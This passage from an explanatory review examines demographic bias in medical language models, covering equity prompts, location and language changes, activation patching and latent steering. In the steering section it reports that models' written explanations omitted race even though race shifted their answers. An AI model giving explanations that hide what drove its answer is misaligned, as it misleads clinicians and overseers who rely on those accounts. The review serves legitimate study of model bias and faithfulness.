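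They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on cases that represented sexes and ethnic groups equally. The gap in accuracy between women and men shrank from 1.6 to 1.0 percentage points. But the model had been more accurate on both women's and men's cases than on cases that left sex out, and after fine-tuning it was less accurate on both. The gaps between ethnic groups widened. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between cases that gave an ethnicity and the same cases without one.

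| Ethnicity | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

The difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups grew from about 6 points to 8. Accuracy for Black patients went from the highest of any group to the lowest, even though the training cases were balanced. Benkirane and colleagues did not have clinicians check whether the demographic details were irrelevant, so some of the original differences may have been justified.

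Fine-tuning worked better in the triage experiment. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases labelled with the urgency levels nurses had chosen. The share of background details, including race, housing and insurance, that changed the model's answer fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. For race alone, the share fell from 16–21%, depending on the group, to 3–5%.

A model could become less sensitive to irrelevant details by ignoring everything added to the record, so the researchers also added facts that should matter. When they wrote that a child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model chose a more urgent level every time, compared with 86% of the time for the original. The fine-tuned model also did well on a separate test of 245 handbook-style cases, but its training data also included 245 such cases, so the two sets may overlap. It may also have learned any bias in the nurses'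 decisions it was trained on.

Instructions meant to promote equity can lead models to add demographics to cases that did not mention them. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, tested 47 models on medical questions with and without a sentence asking for attention to equity. Adding the sentence raised the share of responses that introduced a patient characteristic the question had not stated, such as race or income, from 0.7% to 33.1%, and the share rose in every model. An irrelevant instruction had no such effect, and a clinical instruction of similar length had a much smaller one.

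The 33.1% figure overstates the problem, because in 91% of these responses the model made a general statement about a population without attributing the characteristic to the patient. It attributed an invented characteristic to the patient in only 0.71% of all responses to the equity prompt, and in 0.25% this also changed the answer. When general statements are included, the added demographics changed the answer in 2.4% of responses, almost always to a wrong one.

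In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, a painless inflammation of the thyroid, in a 40-year-old woman whose race was not mentioned. When the prompt asked the model to account for disparities affecting minorities, it discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and changed its diagnosis to Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, although 2.4% of answers became wrong. Either the equity prompt also corrected some answers, or the models that judged the responses wrongly attributed some changes to demographics. Depending on how the instruction was worded, between 14% and 56% of responses added a characteristic, so a hospital that wanted such an instruction could test several versions. Mardian and Liu suggest that an instruction about equity makes the model more likely to mention particular groups because writing about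 equity often mentions them.

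## Experiments that change the patient's country, location or language

Changing a patient's location has effects that are harder to interpret than those of changing their race, because location affects both which infections the patient could have caught and which clinics they can reach. If a model answers differently for a patient in Angola than for the same patient in California, both answers may be right.

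### Moving patients to San Francisco

Asiedu and colleagues tested Gemini Ultra on 52 cases of tropical and infectious disease, including the sleeping sickness case from Uige in Angola. Each case had separate parts for general symptoms, specific symptoms, age and sex, location, and risk factors such as owning animals. The researchers left out parts to see which ones the model needed.

Gemini Ultra named the right disease 46.8% of the time from symptoms alone and 61.5% of the time with the full case, a difference of about eight cases out of 52. It did best with symptoms, location and risk factors but no age or sex. Seven specialists in tropical disease and public health gave a similar ranking when asked which parts of the case had helped them. Most put symptoms first, then risk factors, then location, with age and sex last.

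The researchers then changed every patient's location to San Francisco, where each disease was less likely, and kept everything else the same. Accuracy generally fell. It fell least when the case also gave both kinds of symptoms and the risk factors, and most when it gave little besides the symptoms.

Asiedu and colleagues counted the original disease as the only right answer even after the move, so a lower score does not necessarily mean the model failed. Unless the findings were decisive, a model that diagnosed sleeping sickness in Uige and something else in San Francisco could have made the better choice both times, but it would have scored one out of two. A model that ignored the location and diagnosed sleeping sickness both times would have scored two out of two.

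The solved Uige example in the prompt made the problem worse, because a model that copied the example's answer would have earned a point for diagnosing sleeping sickness in a Californian with no recorded travel.

The pattern of the losses also fits sound reasoning, since a lower prior probability matters most when the findings are ambiguous. Asiedu (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for global health*, reports that the change of location affected the newer Gemini 1.5 less for some diseases, including rabies, which has unusually specific symptoms and risk factors. As with Gemini Ultra, accuracy did not differ significantly by race or gender.

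However, a model that exaggerated the importance of location would produce a similar pattern with larger losses. To tell the difference, the researchers would have needed doctors to diagnose the San Francisco versions again. A model should usually drop a diagnosis of sleeping sickness because of the move, but rarely one of HIV or tuberculosis, since both occur in San Francisco. The experiment was too small to check this for individual diseases, with about one case per disease and five runs per case.

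Asiedu and colleagues were more concerned about travellers. If a health app automatically detected that a user was in San Francisco, the model might overlook a disease the user had caught abroad. One of their additional cases avoids this problem by stating that a man developed a fever, a rash and extreme sleepiness after a holiday in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

A language model wrote most of these additional cases, and one of them may reflect a learned link between sleeping sickness and Africa. The model's instructions were to choose places where the disease was common. For a version of the sleeping sickness case, it invented a South African man living in KwaZulu-Natal, but people don't catch the disease in South Africa. A model that had learned only that sleeping sickness is African could easily make this error. This is a single published example, though, and it doesn't show how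 often the model chose an unsuitable place.

### The same kidney patients in 26 countries

Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, changed only the country in descriptions of real people. Their data came from a health survey of adults in Mirzapur, Bangladesh, and included 112 people with early chronic kidney disease and 172 without it. The prompt listed facts about each person, such as whether they were over 60 or had diabetes, high blood pressure or blood in their urine. The model had to answer 1 for kidney disease or 0 for none. They then replaced Bangladesh with each of 25 other countries.

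The main analysis covered 65 people with kidney disease whom both models had identified correctly when the prompt gave their real country. The table shows how many of them Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model, still identified correctly under each label.

| Country in the prompt | Patients identified, out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, China, Pakistan, Spain, Indonesia, India, Canada, United States | 65 |
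| Finland, Fiji, Australia, United Kingdom, Italy, Nepal, Switzerland, Sri Lanka, France | 57–59 |
| Mauritius, Tonga, Maldives, Bhutan, New Zealand, United Arab Emirates | 53–55 |
| Afghanistan | 51 |
| Norway, Iceland | 50 |

The other model, Mistral 7B, identified all 65 patients with kidney disease under every label except Iceland, where it identified 63. But under the United Arab Emirates label, it wrongly diagnosed the disease in 20 of 91 healthy people, while Qwen3 became less likely to diagnose it. Living in the Emirates instead of Bangladesh cannot both raise and lower the risk, so at least one model shifted its diagnoses in the wrong direction.

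The country could legitimately matter in this experiment because the prompt left out the two measurements doctors mainly use to define chronic kidney disease, estimated GFR and the amount of albumin, a protein, in the urine. The models had to estimate risk from indirect clues, so knowing how common the disease is locally would be useful. It is also unclear whether 65 is the right target for every country label. The survey established that these people in Bangladesh had kidney disease, but a person in Norway with the same listed facts might be less likely to have it.

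Even so, Qwen3's answers did not follow real prevalence. Kidney disease is more common in Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives than in Finland, France and Italy, but Qwen3 identified fewer patients when the prompt named one of the three island countries. It identified eight fewer patients when the prompt named France and no fewer for neighbouring Spain.

This is evidence against the simple explanation that the model was applying accurate knowledge of prevalence. The model could still have used a prevalence shortcut, because models can learn false links from text. Population size seems to fit the results somewhat better, since most of the labels that changed nothing are very populous countries and most of those with the largest effects are small ones. A model that treated the number of kidney patients in a country as the rate of the disease might behave this way. But the fit is loose, because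 Qwen3 lost patients under the United Kingdom and France but not under Canada, which has fewer people than either.

The choice of patients may exaggerate the losses. Munira and Kabir kept only people whom both models had classified correctly under Bangladesh, which left 65 of the 112 patients and 91 of the 172 healthy people. Because the models had already classified every included patient correctly, a new label could only lower the number of correct diagnoses or leave it unchanged. Another label might have helped Qwen3 recognise some of the 47 excluded patients, but the experiment could not detect this. A label that made Qwen3 less likely to diagnose kidney disease might also have corrected some false alarms among the 81 excluded healthy people.

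The statistical tests have the same weakness. Munira and Kabir used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain why more answers changed in one direction than the other. Six changes in the same direction would be significant, because this would happen only about 3% of the time if both directions were equally likely, but the selection of patients had already made one direction impossible.

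However, the results are probably not just noise. Qwen3 also started with all 91 healthy people classified correctly, so random changes should have produced some false diagnoses, but it made none under any label. Some country names therefore seem to have made Qwen3 less likely to diagnose kidney disease. Alternatively, the healthy people may all have been such clear cases that small random changes could not affect their classification.

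The experiment reveals little about Africa because Mauritius, an island in the Indian Ocean, was the only African country among the 26. Asiedu and colleagues used locations in mainland Africa, but their location test replaced them only with San Francisco. Neither experiment compared two African places with different risks, such as Uige and Cape Town. That comparison would help show whether a model links sleeping sickness to the parts of Africa where it occurs or just to Africa as a whole.

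### A Spanish interpreter and a liver infection

A model can infer where a patient comes from even if the case names no place. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models answer medical image questions from clues outside the image, gives an example with GPT-5.4-mini. Asked which condition best explained a patient's symptoms, the model correctly chose echinococcosis, a tapeworm infection that forms hydatid cysts, often in the liver. When the researchers added that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter, the model switched to amoebic liver abscess, which a different parasite causes. Its explanation linked Spanish-speaking patients to areas where that infection is endemic.

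The case didn't say where the patient had lived or travelled, so the model used the patient's language in place of exposure history. GPT-5.4 may have made a similar inference when it diagnosed a tapeworm infection of the brain in "brown" men. The need for a Spanish interpreter is a weak reason to prefer an amoebic liver abscess to echinococcosis, the other liver infection, because echinococcosis also occurs in Spanish-speaking countries, including Argentina, Peru and Spain.

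But the model had almost no other evidence. The researchers ran this case without its images, and the question described no findings, so the first answer was a guess, even though the model's explanation referred to findings. A weak cue can decide the answer in such a case, and the model might have ignored the interpreter if it had seen a scan.

In another text-only case, the same model changed its diagnosis from sarcoidosis to tuberculosis when the researchers added that the patient was uninsured and had little money. They chose these examples because the effect was strong. The examples show that a single sentence about language or money can change a diagnosis, but not how often this happens.

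### The same headache in six languages

The language of the prompt can also affect a model's advice. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same 38-year-old patient in six languages. The patient had a two-week headache that painkillers did not relieve, worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots in their vision. The cause could be minor, or it could be dangerous pressure inside the skull.

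Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the severity from 1 to 10 and recommended the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong ran each version 30 times without a location and 30 times with a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

| Language | Average severity, no location | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
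| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 47% |

Without a location, the severity ratings were nearly identical across languages, but the advice differed. The English and Arabic versions had the most emergency recommendations, even though the English version had the lowest average severity. Some differences, such as the one between English and Spanish, could be chance, but those between English and Japanese or Hindi are too large for that to be likely.

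A misunderstanding of the Japanese does not seem to explain the result. When Gemini translated the Japanese prompt into English and then assessed the translation, it recommended the emergency room in 37% of runs, close to the rate for the original English prompt. The rate also fell when Wong changed the patient's location in an English prompt, from 30% to 7% for Tokyo and to zero for Mumbai.

Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then follows that country's usual approach to care. In Japan, for example, patients commonly see a doctor at a clinic first. The model's written explanations did not mention location, so a doctor reading them would not have noticed the inference. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco could get less urgent advice than an English-speaking neighbour with the same symptoms.

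Wong sensibly recommends telling the model where the patient is, or having the model ask, because a patient's location matters more to their care than their language. But stating the location did not remove the effect of language. When Wong placed every patient in the United States, emergency recommendations ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese, a wider gap than before. If language mattered only as a clue to location, the rates for all six languages should have been close together.

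One possible explanation, which Wong did not test, is that a Chinese speaker in the United States sounds like a visitor or recent immigrant without a regular doctor, for whom the emergency room may be the easiest place to get care. The proposed remedy also adds an instruction to use the healthcare norms of the patient's country, but the tested sentence gave only the location. The experiment used one model and one set of symptoms, and no clinicians judged which advice was right.

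### Disease risk and care norms

The interpreter changed which disease GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed. In Wong's experiment, Gemini described much the same medical problem in every language but recommended different actions. A model can therefore use language to infer a patient's disease risk or care norms, meaning what doctors in a particular place usually do about a problem.

In terms of Bayes' rule, an inference about disease risk changes the log-odds of the disease, while an inference about care norms changes how high those odds must be before a doctor acts. The formula for an unwarranted shift measures only the error in the log-odds. A model could estimate the risk correctly for a Hindi speaker in San Francisco and still give her advice suited to Mumbai, which would be a mistake but not a prevalence shortcut.

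A prompt in French might lead a model to infer that the patient is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where French is the official language, and to raise the odds of sleeping sickness. Or the model might keep the odds the same but recommend a rural health post instead of a hospital. An experiment that recorded only where the model sent the patient could not distinguish these effects.

Following local norms is often reasonable, because countries differ in their equipment and emergency services. For suspected stroke, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French and Korean ones emphasise early MRI, according to *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 30 cases in which an American imaging guideline conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada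 or a European body. OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of them.

Writing the cases in French made little difference. The models still followed the American guideline in 24 to 26 of the 30 cases. This result is hard to reconcile with Wong's explanation, since a model that inferred a country from French should have moved towards French practice. The two do not fully conflict, because the alternative guideline was not always French and the models were older. Still, the result suggests that models do not always infer care norms from the language of the prompt.

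The results also suggest a limit to Wong's remedy. When Bazerbachi and colleagues named the guideline to follow, the three models gave the right answer for 77% to 87% of the American guidelines but only 30% to 37% of the non-American ones. Attaching the full text raised the non-American figure to between 80% and 90%. A model told to follow Angolan norms may therefore need a copy of the Angolan guidelines.

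### When a model understands one language less well

Some answers change between languages for reasons unrelated to inferences about the patient. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched questions in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria, about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

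The average score of five small models that can run on ordinary computers fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. A larger Gemini model's score fell only from 2.00 to 1.75, so the questions were answerable in Hausa. Medical fine-tuning did not help the small models. MedGemma 4B returned nothing for most of the Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answered in Swahili, an unrelated language. These failures reflect the models' limited ability in Hausa, but a researcher who ignored what the models wrote could mistake them for bias against Hausa speakers.

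Some models also express uncertainty less often in languages they handle poorly. In *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored about 91% on a test of expressing uncertainty in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, but 25% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. A model that guesses instead of expressing uncertainty could give whichever disease it associates with the language.

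Weaker ability in French may also explain why Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.0% when Asiedu and colleagues translated their cases into French. The translations kept the patients' locations, so the change of language was unlikely to make the model infer different ones. The accuracy of MedLM Medium, the specialised medical model, fell by only about two percentage points.

Changing the language does not always affect performance much. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B, a medical model, on 4,917 cases of genetic disease in ten languages, and reports consistent performance across the languages. The researchers built the prompts from standard translations of medical terms, which left little room for differences in phrasing. Genetic diseases also depend less than infections on where a patient lives, so the language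 offered fewer clues about risk.

Tropical diseases are a better test of whether a model infers disease risk from language. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) compared three models on Brazilian cases in Portuguese and English. All three were more accurate in English, but by a smaller margin on the 219 cases of tropical disease. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on those cases than on the full set.

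| Model | Portuguese | English |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | +4.8 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +6.1 | +2.7 |
| Sabiá-4 | +7.9 | +3.9 |

The paper suggests that the tropical cases were easier because training text covers diseases such as dengue and Chagas disease well. That would explain a gain in both languages, but the gain was larger in Portuguese. Portuguese text may cover these diseases better, or the use of Portuguese may have led the models to infer that the patient was in Brazil, which would make tropical diagnoses more likely. That inference would raise accuracy for patients with a tropical disease and lower it for patients with similar symptoms but a different disease. Researchers could check for this by counting how often each model wrongly diagnosed a tropical disease in the remaining cases in each language.

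## What interventions inside models show

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the words a model received and recorded how its answer changed. Researchers can also change the numbers inside a model while it computes an answer. This can show whether the model has stored a link between a disease and a group, and whether that link affects what it writes. The method requires access to a model's parameters, so researchers have used it on open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

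### How activation patching works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Part of each update comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time and seems to add facts that the model associates with that token. The numbers a model computes for a particular text are called activations.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Ahsan and colleagues used it to find where OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, represents a patient's sex:

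1. They asked the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, starting with the patient's gender, and recorded the probability *p* that it would write "Male".
2. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the MLP activations for the word "Male" at one layer.
3. They ran the first prompt again, but replaced one token's MLP activations at that layer with the saved ones. The model computed everything after that as usual.
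4. They recorded the new probability of "Male", *p*′.
5. They repeated this for different tokens and layers.

They measured the effect of each patch with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (*p*′ − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The score is the fraction of the possible increase that the patch achieved. If a patch raises the probability of "Male" from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.5. A patch that has no effect scores 0, and one that makes "Male" certain scores 1. A high score at one token and layer means that the activations there can determine which sex the model assigns to the patient.

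### Where models represent sex and race

Ahsan and colleagues averaged the scores over six diseases for which OLMo generated too many female patients. The average was highest at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name, such as "sclerosis" in "multiple sclerosis". Before patching, nearly all of the model's patients with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis were women. When the researchers patched only that location, using saved activations multiplied by two or more, every generated patient was a man. The rest of the description hardly changed, and the text stayed fluent.

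A model's activations for the name of a disease can carry information about the patient's sex. Ahsan and colleagues took activations from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer and patched them into the names of other diseases. When they scaled these activations, all the patients the model invented were men. Activations from "preeclampsia" raised the share of women among invented colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%, even without scaling. The "prostate" patch also worked outside medicine, changing "she" to "he" or "his" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar workers. It therefore seems to represent maleness in general more than anything specific to prostate cancer.

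The researchers repeated the test on three more models. The table shows the percentage of invented patients who were men.

| Model | Disease | Before patching | Patched | Patched and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple sclerosis | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sarcoidosis | 6% | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Multiple sclerosis | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcoidosis | 7% | 92% | 92% |
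| OLMo 2 32B | Multiple sclerosis | 10% | 96% | 96% |

The best layer to patch was 5 in Llama, 16 in Gemma and 39 in OLMo 2. In Llama, patching changed the sex of most patients only when the researchers amplified the activations. An amplified patch shows that a model's activations can control the patient's sex, but it may exaggerate how much they normally do.

Race was harder to change. OLMo-7B made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 21% of real US adults with hepatitis B. Ahsan and colleagues tried to replace the most common group with each of three others, none of which had made up more than 13% of the patients. The table shows the percentage of patients who belonged to the intended group after patching without scaling.

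| Disease | Intended group | Layer 4 | Layer 19 | Layers 14–24 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Black | 72% | 18% | 36% |
| Hepatitis B | White | 13% | 17% | 33% |
| Hepatitis B | Hispanic | 98% | 1% | 97% |
| Sarcoidosis | Asian | 86% | 74% | 78% |
| Sarcoidosis | White | 50% | 48% | 70% |
| Sarcoidosis | Hispanic | 93% | 6% | 91% |

No single layer worked for every group. Patching layer 4 made nearly all the hepatitis B patients Hispanic when that was the intended race, but made only 13% White when the intended race was White. Patching several neighbouring layers often worked better, which suggests that OLMo spreads information about race over its early and middle layers. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. In Gemma 2, patching and scaling one layer gave sarcoidosis patients the intended race 24% of the time on average, compared with 91% for several layers. Overwriting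 more layers should have a larger effect anyway, so this is only moderate evidence that information about race is more spread out than information about sex.

These results support the second link in the chain from training text to diagnosis, because they show that the name of a disease activates information about who tends to have it. But like the earlier vignette experiments, they concern invented patients, not diagnoses.

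### The depression test

Ahsan and colleagues also used patching to test clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, leaving out any that mentioned depression, and replaced words such as "she" and "female" with "patient". They then assigned a sex without further changes to the summary, by patching in activations from "The patient is Male" or "The patient is Female", and asked OLMo-7B whether the patient was at risk of depression. They assigned the patients' race in a similar experiment.

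They calculated the difference in risk as

Δrisk = (1/*N*) Σ (*u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of summaries, *u*ᵢ is 1 if the model answered yes for patient *i* as a woman and 0 if it answered no, and *v*ᵢ is the same for that patient as a man. For race, *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ stand for the answers for the patient as Black and as White.

With patched activations, OLMo-7B answered yes more often for women than for men, by 3.5 ± 2.2 percentage points, and more often for Black patients than for White ones, by 8.25 ± 5.8 points. These are averages over four wordings of the question. When the prompt stated the patient's sex or race instead, the differences were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 points for race. The patched difference for race may be larger because the researchers doubled the activations, or because the wordings differed.

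Some of this demographic sensitivity could be warranted. Ahsan and colleagues cite research finding that doctors diagnose depression more often in women and in Black adults. Determining how much of the sensitivity is warranted would require knowing each group's true risk of depression.

The effects were smaller in a test of diagnosis. The researchers asked OLMo-7B to list possible diagnoses 500 times for each patched group. The average rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 between Black and White patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each came from a single case, so other cases could give different results.

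### Splitting activations into latents

Patching works best when researchers already know which concept they want to change. A sparse autoencoder can help them discover concepts they did not think to look for. It is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum:

activations ≈ *b* + *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + *z*₃*w*₃ + …

Each *w* is a fixed direction in the model's activations, each *z* is the strength of that direction at a given token, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reproduce the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The few active directions, or latents, often match recognisable concepts. Researchers identify these concepts by reading the passages that activate each latent most strongly.

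Ahsan and Wallace applied autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each to the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They found that the public descriptions of some latents did not fit medical text. One latent's description mentioned vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes the latent responded to heart valve replacements. So they used another language model to write new descriptions based on hospital notes.

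To find latents related to race, the researchers recorded each latent's highest strength in each discharge summary of Black and White adults, then trained a simple classifier to predict race from those values. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race. In both models, the most predictive latent responded strongly to "Black" and "African-American". Ranking patients by this latent's strength alone placed a random Black patient above a random White patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, compared with 50% by chance.

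The same latent also responded to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police too. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with a similar mixture in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

### Raising the latent

A latent that responds to certain words does not necessarily affect a model's answers. To test this, Ahsan and Wallace increased its strength while Gemma read 500 hospital summaries, a technique called steering:

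new strength = old strength + *α* × (strength of the most active latent)

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. The prompt asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent and told the model to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then explain. The table shows the change in the share of "yes" answers and how often the model named the race the steering was meant to assign.

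| Model | Latent | Change in "yes" answers | Outputs naming that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +0.51 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +0.80 | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −0.01 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +0.09 | 100% |

An increase of 0.80 means that the larger model changed its answer to "yes" for a net 80% of the patients. The contrast with the White latent suggests that the models associate Black patients with violence. The researchers chose *α* on 100 other summaries by maximising the share of "yes" answers divided by a measure of how garbled the text was. This procedure favours large effects, so the size of the increase is not an estimate of the effect of the word "Black" in an ordinary note.

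The increase is also hard to interpret, because the latent responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration as well as to race. Raising it may have made the model treat the patient as having a violent history as well as being Black. Ahsan and Wallace's own examples suggest that the intervention changed more than race, though they describe it as changing only race. The comparison with White patients isn't perfectly matched either, because the researchers steered with White latents from later layers. In the middle layers, they found only latents that responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

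### Explanations that leave out race

Ahsan and Wallace searched the steered models' explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none, although the models had usually named the patient's race on the line above. In one example, the smaller model originally answered that the note gave no sign of a risk. After steering, it wrote that the patient was African American and at risk, but its explanation cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

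A doctor who read that explanation would have no reason to suspect that race had affected the answer. Written reasoning does sometimes reveal a demographic influence, as when DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included how common diseases were while it chose demographics for invented patients. But the steering experiment shows that an explanation's failure to mention demographics is poor evidence that they had no influence.

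The experiment is a weaker test of models that reason before answering. The prompt asked Gemma for its answer first, so its explanation could only justify a decision it had already written down. The summary also contained nothing about race for Gemma to cite, because the researchers had changed the activations directly. A reasoning model that read "Black" in a note might be more likely to mention race.

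### Removing the latent

If a latent produces biased answers, ablating it (setting its strength to zero) might correct them. Ahsan and Wallace first tested ablation on invented patients and compared it with a one-sentence instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics. The table shows the share of 500 invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | Original | Anti-bias prompt | Latent removed |
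|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Removing the latent worked better than the prompt for all three conditions, but the results were still far from realistic. If the patients were American adults, about 12% of whom are Black, a share of 88% would make the odds of cocaine abuse about 54 times as high in Black people as in everyone else. At a share of 46%, the odds would still be about 6 times as high. Ahsan and Wallace count any decrease as an improvement, but fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common in Black women, so too large a decrease would also be wrong.

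The researchers then used more realistic tasks. In three of them, the model read a real hospital summary and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. The researchers made two versions of each summary, inserting the patient's race as African-American in one and White in the other. A fourth task, which they ran on both models, used 100 written cases of patients who should all receive pain medication.

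Ahsan and Wallace measured the model's preference for "yes" over "no" in log-odds. The table shows how much higher this preference was for Black patients before any correction, and the percentage by which ablation reduced the size of the preference itself, whether toward "yes" or "no". For this test, they ablated every latent related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

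| Task | Model | Black minus White, in log-odds | Reduction in the preference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

The last column slightly understates the effect of ablation. Medical details presumably account for most of a model's preference between "yes" and "no", so even a perfect correction for race might hardly change that preference. The gap between Black and White patients is a better measure. Ablation reduced this gap by 0.05 for fibroids, about a tenth of the original gap, and by 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, about a sixth. It did not change the gap in the other three tests.

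The anti-bias prompt, a single sentence telling the model not to make assumptions based on race, significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests. For cocaine abuse, it over-corrected, making the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients. On real notes, the prompt therefore worked better than removing the latents, though its effect can be unpredictable, as with cocaine abuse.

Some of the original gaps may have been justified. Ahsan and Wallace treat race as irrelevant to these tasks, but they asked whether the patient was "at risk", and a reasonable answer could take population rates into account. If Black women with otherwise identical notes had twice the odds of fibroids, the warranted shift would be 0.69, more than the model's 0.51. Differences in disease rates cannot justify the gaps for pain medication, where the right answer was always yes. On that task, the smaller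 model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

### Why removal may fail on real notes

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that models represent race in one place when a task is simple, but mix it with clinical concepts when they read a full note. Notes contain many indirect clues to race. In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at two hospitals and trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or White. Their best model scored a random Black patient as more likely to be Black than a random White patient 83% of the time at one hospital and 78% at the other. Forty-two physicians could not identify race accurately from the same notes.

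Some clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease, asthma and diabetes, which are more common in Black patients. Others probably reflected how nurses wrote. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness predicted that a patient was White, although these signs matter in every patient. Adding "loving and caring" to a note about a patient's mother changed one model's prediction from Black to White. Deleting race from a record therefore does not prevent a model from inferring it.

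However, these indirect clues cannot fully explain why ablation failed. In Ahsan and Wallace's test, the two versions of each summary contained the same clues and differed only in the race the researchers had inserted. Most of the inserted word's effect on the answer must not have depended on the removed latents. Removing latents from five consecutive layers instead of one did not help either.

A sparse autoencoder may also fail to isolate race at all. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but its activations for the two groups moved further apart through most of its layers. The researchers could not attribute this difference to particular latents in the autoencoder.

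The researchers then added the average difference between the two groups back into the model's activations, which could reverse nearly all the targeted decisions. This suggests that a model can give equal answers, as in some of the medical experiments, and still store associations that could affect its decisions under other conditions. But the researchers multiplied the difference by 5 to 40, so the reversals do not show that a difference of ordinary size would change decisions. Adding the difference also affected Black and White applicants very unequally, with opposite patterns in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5.

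### Epidemiology and stigma in one latent

Gemma's latent responds to material related to both the link between Black women and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which reflects a real difference in disease rates, and the stereotype that Black patients are belligerent. This mixture is the most important result for separating a prevalence shortcut from sound epidemiology, because setting the latent to zero could remove useful knowledge along with the stereotype.

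Each latent in an autoencoder adds the same direction to the model's activations whatever text activates it, and only the strength varies. Removing the latent takes away that contribution in every case, so the resulting change in the answer measures how much the latent mattered but not how much of its effect was warranted.

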